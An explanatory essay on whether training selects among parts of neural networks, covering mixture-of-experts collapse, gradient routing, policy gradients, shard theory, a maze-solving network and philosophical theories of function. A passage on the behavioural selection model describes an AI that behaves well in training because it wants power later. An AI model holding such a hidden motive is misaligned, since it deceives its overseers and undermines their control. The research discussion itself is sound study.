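All the experts learn from the same residual, but an expert with a routing probability of 0.9 learns nine times as fast as one with a probability of 0.1. Training the router on that residual then shifts probability toward the experts whose outputs reduce the error most.

In this simplified layer, the loop eventually stops because the residual shrinks as the experts learn, and the signal that moves the router shrinks with it. Xu and colleagues prove that every expert keeps some probability in the long run, provided the experts learn at all. But if the experts learn slowly compared with the router, the router can concentrate on a few of them long before the residual vanishes.

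Real networks can also get stuck overusing one expert. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026) cites measurements by Sha in which about a third of the layers with experts drifted toward using a single expert when balancing was weak. Sha also found cases where all the tokens of one class went to the same expert, which exceeded its capacity and worsened a standard measure of image quality by 8% to 15%.

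Selection is easier to study in mixtures of experts than among circuits in an ordinary network because engineers specify which weights belong to each expert.

### When a small lead lasts

A small lead need not lead to collapse. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, worked out when it does in a model with two experts. Each time the router chooses an expert, that expert's score rises a little, and all scores also decay toward zero. On average, the score rᵢ changes as follows:

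drᵢ/dt = a × pᵢ − γ × rᵢ

Here a is the reinforcement strength and γ is the decay rate. The model divides the scores by a temperature, T, before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Kiselev proves that an even split between the experts is stable if a is less than 2γT. Above that threshold, any small lead grows until one expert settles into a larger share.

If γ is 0.5 and T is 1, the threshold for a is 1. With a at 0.9, the experts return to an even split after any disturbance. With a at 1.1, whichever expert happened to be ahead ends up with about 75% of the tokens and the other with about 25%. With a at 2, the split is about 98% to 2%.

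The lead is also hard to reverse. In the last case, the model's solution implies that a constant outside push in favour of the losing expert makes it take over only if the push exceeds about 0.53. Removing the push after the takeover doesn't undo the change. An expert can therefore be dominant because of conditions that no longer exist.

In this model, being chosen by the router raises an expert's score, regardless of how well the expert performs. The model's results follow from assuming this feedback loop, so they can't show how strong the loop is in a real network.

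Kiselev also trained small networks in which two experts, each able to fit only a straight line, had to learn a target with two separate parts. Without a strong bias toward either expert, a network with a smooth router used both and switched between them near the right place. A strong bias made it collapse to one expert, and its error increased.

In this task, each expert could succeed on different inputs. Feedback can then produce useful specialisation, because the expert that is ahead on one kind of input receives more of that kind, while the other expert receives the rest. The same feedback causes collapse when one expert is ahead on every kind of input.

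### Why a neglected expert recovers slowly

A neglected expert may remain neglected even when the router has good reason to use it. With two experts, let x be the probability of the neglected one, and let its advantage be how much more the loss would fall if probability moved toward it rather than toward its rival. For a router trained by gradient descent, the equations of Xu and colleagues give

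dx/dt = 2 × x² × (1 − x)² × advantage

The small probability x enters twice. When x is small, changing the expert's score barely changes the loss, so the score gets a weak push. The change in the score then barely changes the probability. In the replicator equation for two types, x enters only once:

dx/dt = x × (1 − x) × advantage

If the advantage stays at 1, the time an expert needs to reach a probability of one half is very different under the two rules:

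| Starting probability | Router trained by gradient descent | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |

A rare but superior type can spread through a biological population fairly quickly because its share multiplies at a constant rate. When experts compete to be chosen by a router, a superior expert that starts out rare takes about ten times as long to spread if its starting probability is ten times smaller. In this respect, the competition between experts protects the incumbent much more than ordinary natural selection does.

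Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in transformers with experts by comparing pairs of training runs. In one run of each pair, they removed the difference between the router's gradients for one expert and a comparison expert on a given class of inputs. Recovery took longer in these runs, whether or not the experts had a limit on how many tokens they could process. This is evidence that recovery depends on an expert's advantage on particular inputs, and that an expert that is equally mediocre on all inputs is less likely to recover.

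### Rules that keep experts in use

Designers usually prevent collapse by making success costly. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form of the *load-balancing loss*, which training adds to the main loss after multiplying it by a small weight:

balancing loss = n × sum over the experts of (fᵢ × Pᵢ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, the balancing loss is 1 if they share the tokens and the probability equally, and 4 if one expert gets all of both.

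The fraction fᵢ comes from a count, so it provides no gradient. The probability Pᵢ does, and that gradient is proportional to fᵢ. Gradient descent therefore pushes down the probability of an expert with 70% of the tokens seven times as strongly as that of an expert with 10%. This resembles selection that favours rare types in biology, which can keep several types in a population when simple competition would leave only one.

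A newer method, loss-free balancing, leaves the loss unchanged and instead adds a separate bias to each expert's score before the router picks the top few. After each batch, it lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few.

A balancing loss has little effect if its weight is too small and harms the main task if its weight is too large, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026). Kiselev found a threshold in a small network that chose one expert per input. When the network had a fixed bias toward one expert, weak penalties barely changed the collapse, but penalties above the threshold spread the load and reduced the error.

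Part of the difficulty is that balancing serves two purposes. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes preventing collapse from evening out the load on the hardware. The hardware runs best when every expert does the same amount of work, but language may need some experts much more often than others. Kiselev cites a preprint in which Mouzouni argues that, during training, openly available models first balance the load, then specialise, and later relax the balance in favour of quality.

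Experts can have equal total loads across a batch and still compete for particular inputs. For example, one may handle nearly all the mathematics and another nearly all the French. To tell whether an expert has displaced the others, researchers have to check the routing probabilities for individual tokens as well as the total loads.

The balancing rules make experts a mixed example of differential retention. The number of tokens an expert receives depends partly on what it computes, but a balancing rule can keep a poor expert in use just because it has too few tokens.

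### Learning that collects in a chosen region

Designers can also give a region of the network a head start on purpose. *Gradient routing*, introduced by Cloud and colleagues in 2024, makes chosen training examples update only a chosen part of a network by blocking their gradients to all the other weights. If a designer does this with examples about virology, that knowledge should collect in one region, which the designer can later delete. Unlike a router in a mixture of experts, which selects the parts that run, gradient routing can leave every part running and restrict only which parts learn.

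The region can also learn things the designers didn't direct to it. Cloud and colleagues directed a language model's learning about the word "California" to one dimension of its internal activations, and that dimension afterwards influenced related words too. They call this effect *absorption*.

The proposed explanation is similar to gradient starvation. What the region has learned also lowers the error on related, unrouted examples, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

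A calculation with two equally useful parts shows how strong the effect could be. Each part is the product of two equal weights, and each product starts at 0.001. Suppose routed examples first raise one part to 0.1 and leave the other unchanged. Ordinary training then adjusts both until they add up to 1. Both grow at the same percentage rate, so the first part stays 100 times as large as the second and finishes at about 0.99. It absorbs nearly all of the later learning, although none of that learning was routed to it.

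Absorption could be useful when designers can't label all the relevant examples. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues tested a variant called selective gradient masking on two tasks, removing one language from a bilingual model and removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, masking removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other abilities than filtering the training data did. Filtering lets every mislabelled example train the whole network. With masking, if the chosen region already holds much of the knowledge in such an example, the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

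An unrouted example that requires something quite different from what the region has learned would still train other parts of the network, so absorption should be greatest among closely related examples.

### Two rewards for the same action

In reinforcement learning, a network's behaviour affects which examples it gets. A network that always turns left in a maze collects no experience of turning right. The simplest version of this feedback loop has two actions, A and B, whose probabilities are the softmax of two scores. Suppose both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50, and both actions always earn a reward of 1.

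A standard learning rule, the policy gradient, samples an action and then changes the scores according to the reward:

change in the chosen action's score = step size × reward × (1 − its probability)

change in the other action's score = −step size × reward × its probability

Suppose the step size is 0.4. If the first sample is A, its score rises by 0.2 and B's falls by 0.2, which raises A's probability to 0.60. If the second sample is also A, each score moves about 0.16 further in the same direction, and A's probability becomes 0.67. The network is then about twice as likely to choose A as B, although B would have earned the same reward.

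On average, the preference does not feed itself. The network now chooses A more often and earns a reward each time, but each further reward for A has a smaller effect. When A's probability is 0.60, choosing A again widens the gap between the scores by 0.32, while choosing B narrows it by 0.48. Since A is about one and a half times as likely as B, the two effects cancel on average. The preference arose by chance, much as a harmless mutation can become common in a small population.

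The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, before updating the scores. Here the average is 1, so the reward for either action becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and neither score changes. A's probability stays at 0.50 however many times the network samples it. This requires a baseline that is already accurate. If the baseline starts at 0 and has to be learned, the first few rewards still shift the probabilities.

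A baseline doesn't solve every problem of an early lead, because subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Suppose B earns 1 more than A, but its probability has fallen to 0.01. Each step then moves the gap between the scores toward B by only about 0.008 on average, compared with 0.2 when the two actions are equally likely. Like the neglected expert, B is rarely tried, so the network has few chances to learn that B is better.

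The main check on this loop is exploration. Designers often reward a network for keeping its choices varied, or make it act at random some of the time. The loop can also end when the environment changes and the favoured behaviour starts to get less reward than average.

### Shard theory

Shard theory applies this loop to the origin of an agent's goals. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. CHAI's summary of the proposal, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. A *shard* is a computation learned in this way, which steers behaviour in the contexts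 where it was reinforced.

*Credit assignment* is the process of determining which computations to reinforce after a reward. *Shard Theory*, David Udell's 2022 overview, illustrates it with a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The taste triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever computations had just been active, including one that makes him reach for red discs. That computation is now more likely to activate when the baby sees another lollipop. If it gets him that lollipop too, the resulting reward strengthens it again.

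A large weight product grows because it is large, and a favoured expert improves because the router sends it examples. The reaching computation's loop has an extra step, since the computation grows by changing the world in a way that brings about the event that strengthens it. Udell notes that this kind of control is absent in supervised learning, where a network's outputs don't affect its later inputs.

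The theory also has to explain why the baby doesn't keep every habit that happened to precede a reward. Many of the computations active before the lollipop will have caused random twitches, and crude credit assignment strengthens those too. Udell answers that twitches don't reliably lead to more rewards and are just as likely to lead to something unpleasant, so the computations behind them won't keep growing and will leave at most a few isolated tics.

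The two-action example partly supports this answer. Without a baseline, a useless preference can grow by chance, but on average it doesn't tend to grow further. A computation that leads to more reward than usual does tend to grow further. How quickly training separates the two depends on how much random variation the learning rule allows.

Gradient descent assigns credit more precisely than the brain does in Udell's account. One crude rule he considers would strengthen everything active during the last 30 seconds, minus whatever was active just before. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affected the probability of the action. It leaves an inactive ReLU unit unchanged, and it can weaken an active unit that made a different action more likely. Besides strengthening existing computations, it can build new ones out of parts that previously did something else.

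Udell suggests that sophisticated shards would eventually act to protect themselves. For example, someone might turn down an offer from a prestigious law school because the work would reward a selfish streak they dislike in themselves. On his account, their other values keep them away from rewards that would strengthen the selfish one. This would be a strong form of entrenchment, since the dominant shards would control competing shards' chances of growth. Unlike the simple loop, it would require an agent that can predict how its experiences will change it.

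Udell acknowledged in the overview that shard theory has no good explanation for why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, because the theory assumes a fixed and fairly crude mechanism of credit assignment. Udell also wrote that the theory would probably not work out, since such attempts usually fail.

### A network that looks for cheese

The best-known test of shard theory uses a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned the same rewards. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top right instead.

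Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. From three distances in each maze, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network pursued several goals and that context determined which one it followed.

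According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier post about the same project, Turner had proposed checking whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after allowing for path length. An agent that only wanted its reward soon should respond to path length, while a computation triggered by the sight of nearby cheese might respond to straight-line distance, even through walls. As predicted, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was further away in a straight line.

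This is a success for the theory, but other theories could probably explain it too. The network's layers combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, so things close together in the image might affect each other more, regardless of the history of rewards.

The researchers also wrongly predicted that the mouse would go for the cheese more often when it was choosing near the top-right corner, where it had found cheese in training. With other factors held constant, it went for the cheese less often there, and they said they didn't understand why. They withdrew their first description of the mouse as having one goal for cheese and another for the corner, because some of its behaviour fitted neither.

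Mini and colleagues then examined a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and found that 11 of the channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activations in these channels with ones from another maze changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a large value often sent the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze.

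They described these channels as part of circuits for the goal of reaching the cheese. But the channels may only represent where the cheese is, and other parts of the network may determine whether the mouse wants it. One of their results fits this simpler interpretation. They measured how the presence of cheese changed the layer's activations. When they subtracted that change, the mouse often behaved as if it could not see the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more eager. Adding it should have had some effect if it strengthened the mouse's desire, but little if it only repeated what the mouse could already see.

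Changing all 11 channels steered the mouse less reliably than moving the actual cheese did, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

The larger problem for shard theory is that these experiments examined only the finished network. They show several context-dependent influences on behaviour, as shard theory predicts, but not that any of them grew by steering the mouse into rewards. A direct test would train two networks from the same starting weights. One would choose its own moves, and the other would learn only from a recording of another network's moves and rewards. If this feedback loop matters, strengthening a tendency early in training should have a larger lasting effect in the first network, because only that network's tendencies can change the rewards it learns from.

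### Why should behaviour divide into shards?

Learning from past rewards doesn't by itself imply that an agent consists of shards. In machine learning terms, shards would be subnetworks that each produce a rewarded behaviour and are only loosely connected to one another. The current situation would activate some of them, depending on how much it resembles the situations in which they earned rewards. These would then compete to determine the action, perhaps through a softmax like the one in the two-action example.

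A network could organise the same behaviour in other ways. It might first compute which action fits the situation and then carry out only that one, so that the alternatives never compete as behaviours. Or its circuits might be so entangled that each reward slightly changes the probability of every action, with no separate parts to call shards. Policy gradients are compatible with all of these arrangements, because they reinforce the network's actions whatever structure produces them.

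A later experiment found that a network's goals shared more of its channels than a simple picture of shards would suggest. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it could reach a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, and the strength of their activation indicated which one to pursue next. Adding one fixed number to every activation in a layer changed the network's first choice from the blue key to the green one in 94% of trials.

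The same network also kept a reinforced habit when it was no longer useful. In mazes without locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. During training, it could finish a maze with all three locks only by getting the blue key first. The habit fits shard theory's emphasis on the history of rewards, even though the network's internals don't look much like a set of separate shards. The thesis studied one small network in one kind of maze, mostly at a single point in training, so other networks may divide their goals differently.

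### What does reward select for?

In a discussion of shard theory on the Alignment Forum, LawrenceC argued that strengthening behaviour that earns reward could at least plausibly produce a network that cares about reward itself. The argument is that as an AI trains on a wider range of tasks, fewer simple goals will match the reward on all of them, so training should favour agents that pursue some representation of the reward over agents that pursue an imperfect substitute.

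The main reply was that training can only reinforce what the agent has done. Suppose a program playing StarCraft could earn an enormous reward through a glitch, but only by performing 300 precise actions in a row. A program that wanted reward above all would look for the glitch. But even if each action had a 50% chance of occurring, the whole sequence would happen about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts. Meanwhile, ordinary strategies would earn rewards and become more common, which could make the sequence even less likely.

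The reply shows that reward alone doesn't determine the result, because early successes limit which behaviours training can later compare. It is less convincing against the weaker claim that agents will pursue something close to reward in familiar situations. As another participant pointed out, programs trained to maximise their score in Atari games also tend to score well from starting positions they haven't seen.

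Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, generalised this kind of reasoning in 2025. Their *behavioural selection model* treats an AI's decisions as the product of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that influence what it does. A pattern gains or loses influence depending on whether training reinforces or discourages the behaviour it causes. A pattern could be a desire for reward or a long-term plan, whereas shard theory assumes simple habits tied to particular contexts.

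The model implies that quite different motives can be equally fit. An AI might do well in training because it wants the reward, because it has many separate habits that happen to earn it, or because it wants power later and expects good behaviour to help it gain that power. If all three motives lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, and the outcome depends on other things, such as which motive arises most easily from the AI's starting weights and earlier training. The equally good frequencies in modular addition pose the same problem, but in that case researchers can list the candidates and measure the advantage each one starts with.

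The model also leaves out that gradient descent can update two patterns differently even when they cause the same action, because the size of each update depends on how the pattern's weights affect the action's probability. For example, a pattern with a larger weight product can grow faster than one that leads to the same behaviour. So knowing what a pattern makes an AI do is not always enough to predict whether training will strengthen it.

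## Do circuits form a population in the sense that selection needs?

Researchers often say a circuit is *for* something, such as copying a label, even if it sometimes fails to do it. Many philosophers base such claims in biology on natural selection. Circuits don't reproduce, so a similar claim about them needs a theory of function that doesn't require reproduction. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed one, but it applies only to members of a population.

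### Functions without copies

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) defines a trait's function as whatever it did that made it reproduce more than its rivals or outlast them. Garson argues that outlasting rivals explains everything that philosophers wanted copying to explain. Biologists who say that a zebra's stripes are for deterring biting flies are explaining why zebras have stripes. They wouldn't say that the stripes are for entertaining tourists, and they would accept that some stripes fail to deter flies. If outlasting rivals supports the same kinds of claims, requiring copying looks arbitrary.

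Garson's main example is the synapse. If researchers cover one of a newborn kitten's eyes, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. But if the kitten sees nothing with either eye, about as many cells as usual go on responding to both eyes. Disuse alone therefore can't explain the loss, and the active connections must somehow drive out the inactive ones. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) describes evidence that the connections compete for a substance that the receiving neuron makes and synapses need to survive. When experimenters supplied extra of this substance, the inputs from the two eyes did not separate into their usual bands. When they took it away, the inputs from both eyes decayed.

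Garson doesn't count every strengthened synapse as selected. Many synapses grow stronger whenever one neuron helps make another fire, without loss to any other synapse. Garson calls this *neural construction*, and he bases his answer to Crick's charge of triviality on the distinction between construction and selection. Construction also tends to put connections where the brain will use them, which leaves less for later selection to remove.

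By this standard, much of what gradient descent does is construction. It calculates which changes will help and makes them, and a part can grow this way without taking anything from another. The best case for selection comes from parts that compete to reduce the same residual.

### Why rocks on a beach are not a population

Garson requires a population because his theory would otherwise imply that rocks have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist erosion, but nobody thinks that resisting erosion is the function of their hardness, or that a rock that wears away has malfunctioned. Garson's first answer was that scattered rocks aren't a population because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting, as members of a population do.

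The philosopher Karen Neander then asked about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that each rock touches only a few neighbours, whereas members of a population affect many of the others. However, Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, points out that in a pile of three rocks each can touch both of the others, and Brandon Conley imagined a machine that shakes a container of rocks until they have all collided.

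Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, therefore redefined a population as individuals of the same type that use a common resource and thereby affect one another's ability to use it. Animals drinking from a small pool qualify, because what one drinks is no longer there for the others. They would also qualify if they helped one another reach the water. Rocks don't qualify, because a hard rock that grinds down a soft one doesn't use up anything the soft one needed.

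In a neural network, the residual is the obvious candidate for the common resource. The comparison with synapses is closest when training includes weight decay, because decay shrinks redundant parts. Without decay, a redundant part stops growing when the residual runs out. A competing part can still shrink it if it makes some answers worse, as the contrast unit does to the brightness unit.

### Is the population requirement too weak or too strict?

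Ruth Millikan's version of the theory, one of the originals, does require copying, but her defenders think it can already account for synapses. A chameleon might take on a pattern that no chameleon has shown before. The pattern would still have the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism in its skin evolved to hide chameleons by producing such patterns. Millikan calls this a *derived* function. Roloff suggests that a strengthened synapse gets its function in the same way, from a mechanism that evolved to strengthen whatever led to success.

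A circuit could similarly get its function from the training procedure, which engineers designed to reduce error. Circuits would then have functions whether or not they compete. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but objects that it can be hard to tell which mechanism a function comes from. For instance, one brain area helps people recognise written words, and its function might derive from a mechanism for seeing shapes, for communicating or for tracking regularities.

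This objection is weaker for networks, because someone chose the loss and wrote it down. Garson also offers his theory only for biological functions, so applying it to a trained network already extends it. But we can't infer from a derived function whether selection took place among the circuits, so it can't replace the population requirement in answering that question.

Garson also denies that requiring copying would solve the problem of the rocks. Clay crystals can perhaps grow, split and pass on their structure, but a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned. Millikan's theory therefore also needs a further restriction.

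Roloff has two other objections that bear on networks. The first is that it's unclear where a population ends. Suppose an octopus has one synapse that makes it attack crabs and another that makes it retreat, and a painful encounter leaves it with only the second. Garson treats the two synapses as the population. But they also share nutrients with the rest of the brain, and their survival depends on whether the octopus outcompetes its rivals. Garson's later definition excludes the rival animals because they aren't the same type of thing as a synapse, but it leaves open how many other synapses to include. The same question arises for a network because all its parts share one loss.

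Roloff's other objection is that a population without reproduction can only shrink, so persistence can't explain how a trait spread. He considers crystals that grow at different rates, and leaves open whether growth makes a trait more common or just makes some individuals larger. In the one-hidden-layer networks that Chizat studied, there is good reason to treat growth as making a trait more common, because enlarging a neuron has the same effect as adding identical copies of it. Nobody has shown this for circuits that span many layers.

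The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat (2021) thinks Garson's requirement is too strict. In *Function, persistence, and selection*, he notes that biologists often apply natural selection to individuals that don't interact. Two strains of bacteria can grow in unlimited food without affecting each other, and if one divides faster, its share still rises. Bourrat would accept that a hard rock has the function of resisting erosion, but would call that function uninteresting. He suggests that functions come in degrees, which the Price equation might measure.

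Garson replies that functions should not depend on an investigator's choices. Someone who defines a population as the wolves of Idaho could just as well have chosen a larger or smaller area, but that choice doesn't change whether two wolves affect each other's access to food. This reply is especially strong for networks, because the Price equation gave three quite different amounts of selection for a single training step, depending on how one measured a unit's share. Garson's test is easier to apply, since a researcher can delete one part and see whether another grows.

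Bourrat explains why selection without multiplication achieves so little in nature. A chance improvement can't spread without multiplication, so random changes are very unlikely to produce anything as complex as an eye. Gradient descent avoids this limit because its changes aren't random and it can improve the same part thousands of times in a row.

### Which parts of a network qualify?

The answer depends on which parts one has in mind:

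| Unit | Do the units vary? | Does success depend on what the unit does? | Do units affect one another's persistence? | Does the unit keep its identity? | Does training copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Yes | Yes, but what it does depends on the other weights | Yes, through the residual and through products of weights | Yes, it keeps its place | No |
| Neuron | Yes | Yes, while it is active | Yes, if it responds to the same examples as others | It keeps its place, but what it computes can change | No |
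| Feature direction | Yes | Partly, since a head start also counts | Yes, in some small networks | Sometimes, though it can rotate or move to other neurons | No |
| Circuit | Yes, where researchers can tell circuits apart | Yes, in the clearest cases | Sometimes, but circuits can also share parts | Often unclear, because training rebuilds it | No |
| Behavioural tendency | Yes | Yes, when reward depends on behaviour | Yes, since choosing one action rules out others | Only as a pattern of behaviour | No, though the network repeats the behaviour |

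Circuits do recognisable things, but it can be hard to say whether the circuit at step 10,000 is the same one as at step 1,000. Individual weights are easy to follow through training, but a weight does nothing recognisable alone. Neurons in small networks are a reasonable compromise. The frequencies a network can use for modular addition are another, because researchers can list them before training and measure each one at every step.

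Circuits also overlap. Suppose one circuit consists of units A and B and another of units B and C. If training strengthens B because the first circuit uses it, the second circuit becomes stronger too. The two might compete for the residual while sharing a unit, so it would be wrong to treat their sizes as separate shares of a total. The nine attention heads that appeared in all of BERT's subnetworks are a real example of this overlap.

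Researchers usually find a circuit by studying the finished network. They may then trace its parts back to the start of training and see that those parts grew, but this is a poor test of selection because they chose the parts for being important at the end. To avoid this bias, researchers have to identify candidate circuits early in training and track all of them, including those that do not become important. Two researchers may also find different circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well.

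*Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, argues that a "shard" leaves its imprint on a network through gradient descent, and that there is no reason for the imprint to be concentrated in one place. The post seems to use "shard" for patterns in the world, whereas in shard theory it means a learned computation, but the argument could apply to both. If a tendency is spread over all the weights, there may be no separate part whose growth one could measure.

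One reply was that a network's algorithm might still divide into clear parts in some other description of the weights, even if those parts don't match neurons or layers. Another was that if a pattern matters only in certain situations, it should show up in the activations in those situations, however widely its weights are spread. The frequencies in modular addition support both replies. Each frequency is spread over the embeddings of all 59 numbers, yet Ding and colleagues could measure its strength, change that strength and observe how the change affected the frequency's survival.

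Being spread out therefore doesn't prevent a unit from undergoing selection. The harder problem is finding the right description when, unlike in modular addition, nobody knows in advance what to look for.

### Why circuits are not like selfish genes

In biology, a gene can spread even though it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. An animal normally passes a gene that it carries in a single copy to about half its offspring. If a gene is instead passed to 90% of the offspring but reduces their number from 10 to 8, about 7 offspring will carry it, compared with 5 for an ordinary gene.

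Gradient descent leaves little room for this, because every weight changes according to its effect on the same loss. For a small step,

change in loss ≈ sum over the weights of (slope × change in weight)

Each weight changes by −η × slope, where η is the learning rate, so

change in loss ≈ −η × sum over the weights of slope²

A square can't be negative, so no term in this sum raises the loss. In the six-weight network, the formula predicts that the first step will lower the loss by about 0.019, and the actual fall is about 0.017. The contrast unit's output weight accounts for 0.016 of the predicted fall and the brightness unit's for 0.001. The brightness unit may lose out to the contrast unit later, but neither can gain from a change that makes the whole network do worse.

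The argument applies to small steps and to the loss at the moment of the update. With large steps, changes that would each help alone can do harm together. Suppose a model outputs the sum of two weights that both start at 0, and the target is 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient descent moves each weight to 1. Either change alone would have removed the error, but together they make the output 2, which is as far from the target as before. Many optimisers also carry over part of their earlier steps, so a weight can keep moving after the change has stopped helping.

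A part can also lower the current loss and still leave the network worse off in the end, as the colour detector did in the experiments on gradient starvation. Unlike the selfish gene, the detector grew by lowering the training loss. It did harm because the choice of training examples made colour look more reliable than it was. In reinforcement learning, a part could influence which examples the network collects by changing its behaviour, but the formula covers only the examples already collected.

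### Parts that persist without helping

A part can remain in a network without lowering the loss. Without weight decay to remove them, unused remnants of the random starting weights or of an earlier circuit can last to the end of training, so their survival is not evidence that they are useful.

A ReLU unit that is never active, such as max(0, left − 2), gets no gradient. Weight decay shrinks its weight and bias but doesn't make it active. Halving both, for example, gives max(0, 0.5 × left − 1), which is still always 0. If the unit receives its input from an earlier layer, changes in that layer may eventually make it active, but the unit doesn't influence those changes.

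Other parts persist because the rest of the network has adapted to them. Suppose the output is a − b, the target is 1, a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. The output is correct, so neither part receives any gradient. Here b only cancels the excess in a, and a network with a at 1 and b at 0 would do just as well. But deleting b alone would raise the output to 1.5, so a researcher who tests parts by removing them would conclude that b is useful. If each part is the square of a weight, mild weight decay slowly shrinks both parts until b is almost 0.

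Deleting a part from the finished network measures how much the network now depends on it. To learn whether the network could have learned to perform as well without the part, one would have to remove it early and train the rest without it.

### Subagents and coalitions

In some forum discussions, people ask whether selection during training might produce *subagents*, parts of a network that each pursue their own goal. *Selection processes for subagents*, which describes itself as rough thoughts, suggests several ways this could happen.

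One possible reason for a brain to contain more than one planner is speed. An animal that meets a predator may have to prepare to fight or flee before it knows how strong the predator is. It could prepare both plans at once, in separate parts of its brain, and choose between them when it finds out. If making each plan requires a search for good actions, the brain would contain two planners. The post suggests testing this in a network by withholding a crucial fact until the last layer, which would force the earlier layers to prepare for every possibility.

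Another argument is that small circuits may be easier for training to find, because they constrain fewer weights and so are compatible with more settings of the rest. If several small circuits, each handling a different goal, can approximate one large circuit, training might find the small ones first. The post also proposes that networks might form subagents because they model other agents, because they face goals that change separately, or because internal critics improve performance.

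These reasons suggest why a network made of subagents might perform well or be easy to reach, but they don't imply that the subagents compete for survival inside it. Both planners would persist because each is useful in its own situation, much as an animal keeps both its liver and its kidneys. The argument about size also assumes that training favours whatever is compatible with the most parameter settings, but gradient descent follows a path from its starting point and doesn't sample settings evenly. The post proposes experiments but reports no results, and it treats the existence of subagents as unsettled even in the human brain.

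A related argument suggests that circuits in a network might form coalitions for reasons similar to those in biology. In a population of 1,000, natural selection can't reliably favour a variant whose advantage is much smaller than one in a thousand, because chance has a larger effect. Many weak chemical pathways in a cell pass through one shared core, possibly because a change in any of them then has an effect large enough for selection to act on. This makes the pathways more dependent on one another. If the members of such a coalition also suppress cheating and reproduce together, they may become a new individual, as cells did when they formed animals.

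The comparison between circuits and a population under selection is so far mainly an analogy, and two features of gradient descent weaken it. First, gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight, so it can act on even a weak pathway, and the noise from random samples of data tends to average out over many steps. Second, no part of the network gains by raising the loss, so there is much less cheating to suppress.

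Weight decay might provide a better basis for the argument. A pathway shrinks if the gradient it gets from the residual is too small to offset decay, so several weak pathways might last longer if they shared a part that receives enough gradient from all of them. One could test this by comparing how long the same weak features last with and without a shared layer.

### Does training run out of variation?

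If selection only removes variants, there is eventually no variation left to select from, which was the objection to Changeux's theory of synapses. Gradient descent creates some new variants, because neurons change what they respond to during training. But a permanently inactive neuron can't change in this way, and such neurons can accumulate.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues showed that the resulting damage can be large. In one experiment, they trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photographs apart. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a simple linear network's. The network had become worse at learning, rather than forgetting what it had learned, because the researchers tested it on the task it had just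 practised. More of its units were inactive, its weights were larger, and its units' outputs were less varied.

Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps a running score for each unit:

usefulness = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

Periodically, the method replaces a few of the units with the lowest scores. A new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's outputs. Its score also starts at zero, so the method protects it from removal until it has had time to learn. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn new tasks. Dohare and colleagues concluded that learning indefinitely requires a continuing source of random variation in addition to gradient descent. Weight decay also helped, partly by keeping the weights small.

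The method is closer to natural selection than ordinary training is, because it removes units that do little and adds random new ones. But it doesn't copy anything, since the new units aren't based on the successful ones. It is also meant for tasks that keep changing, so its success doesn't show that a network trained once on fixed data would run out of variation.

Later work suggests that replacing whole units isn't always best. In 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared it to replacing individual weights. Replacing weights worked better in small networks and in networks that rescale their activations between layers. The two methods did about equally well in larger networks without such rescaling.

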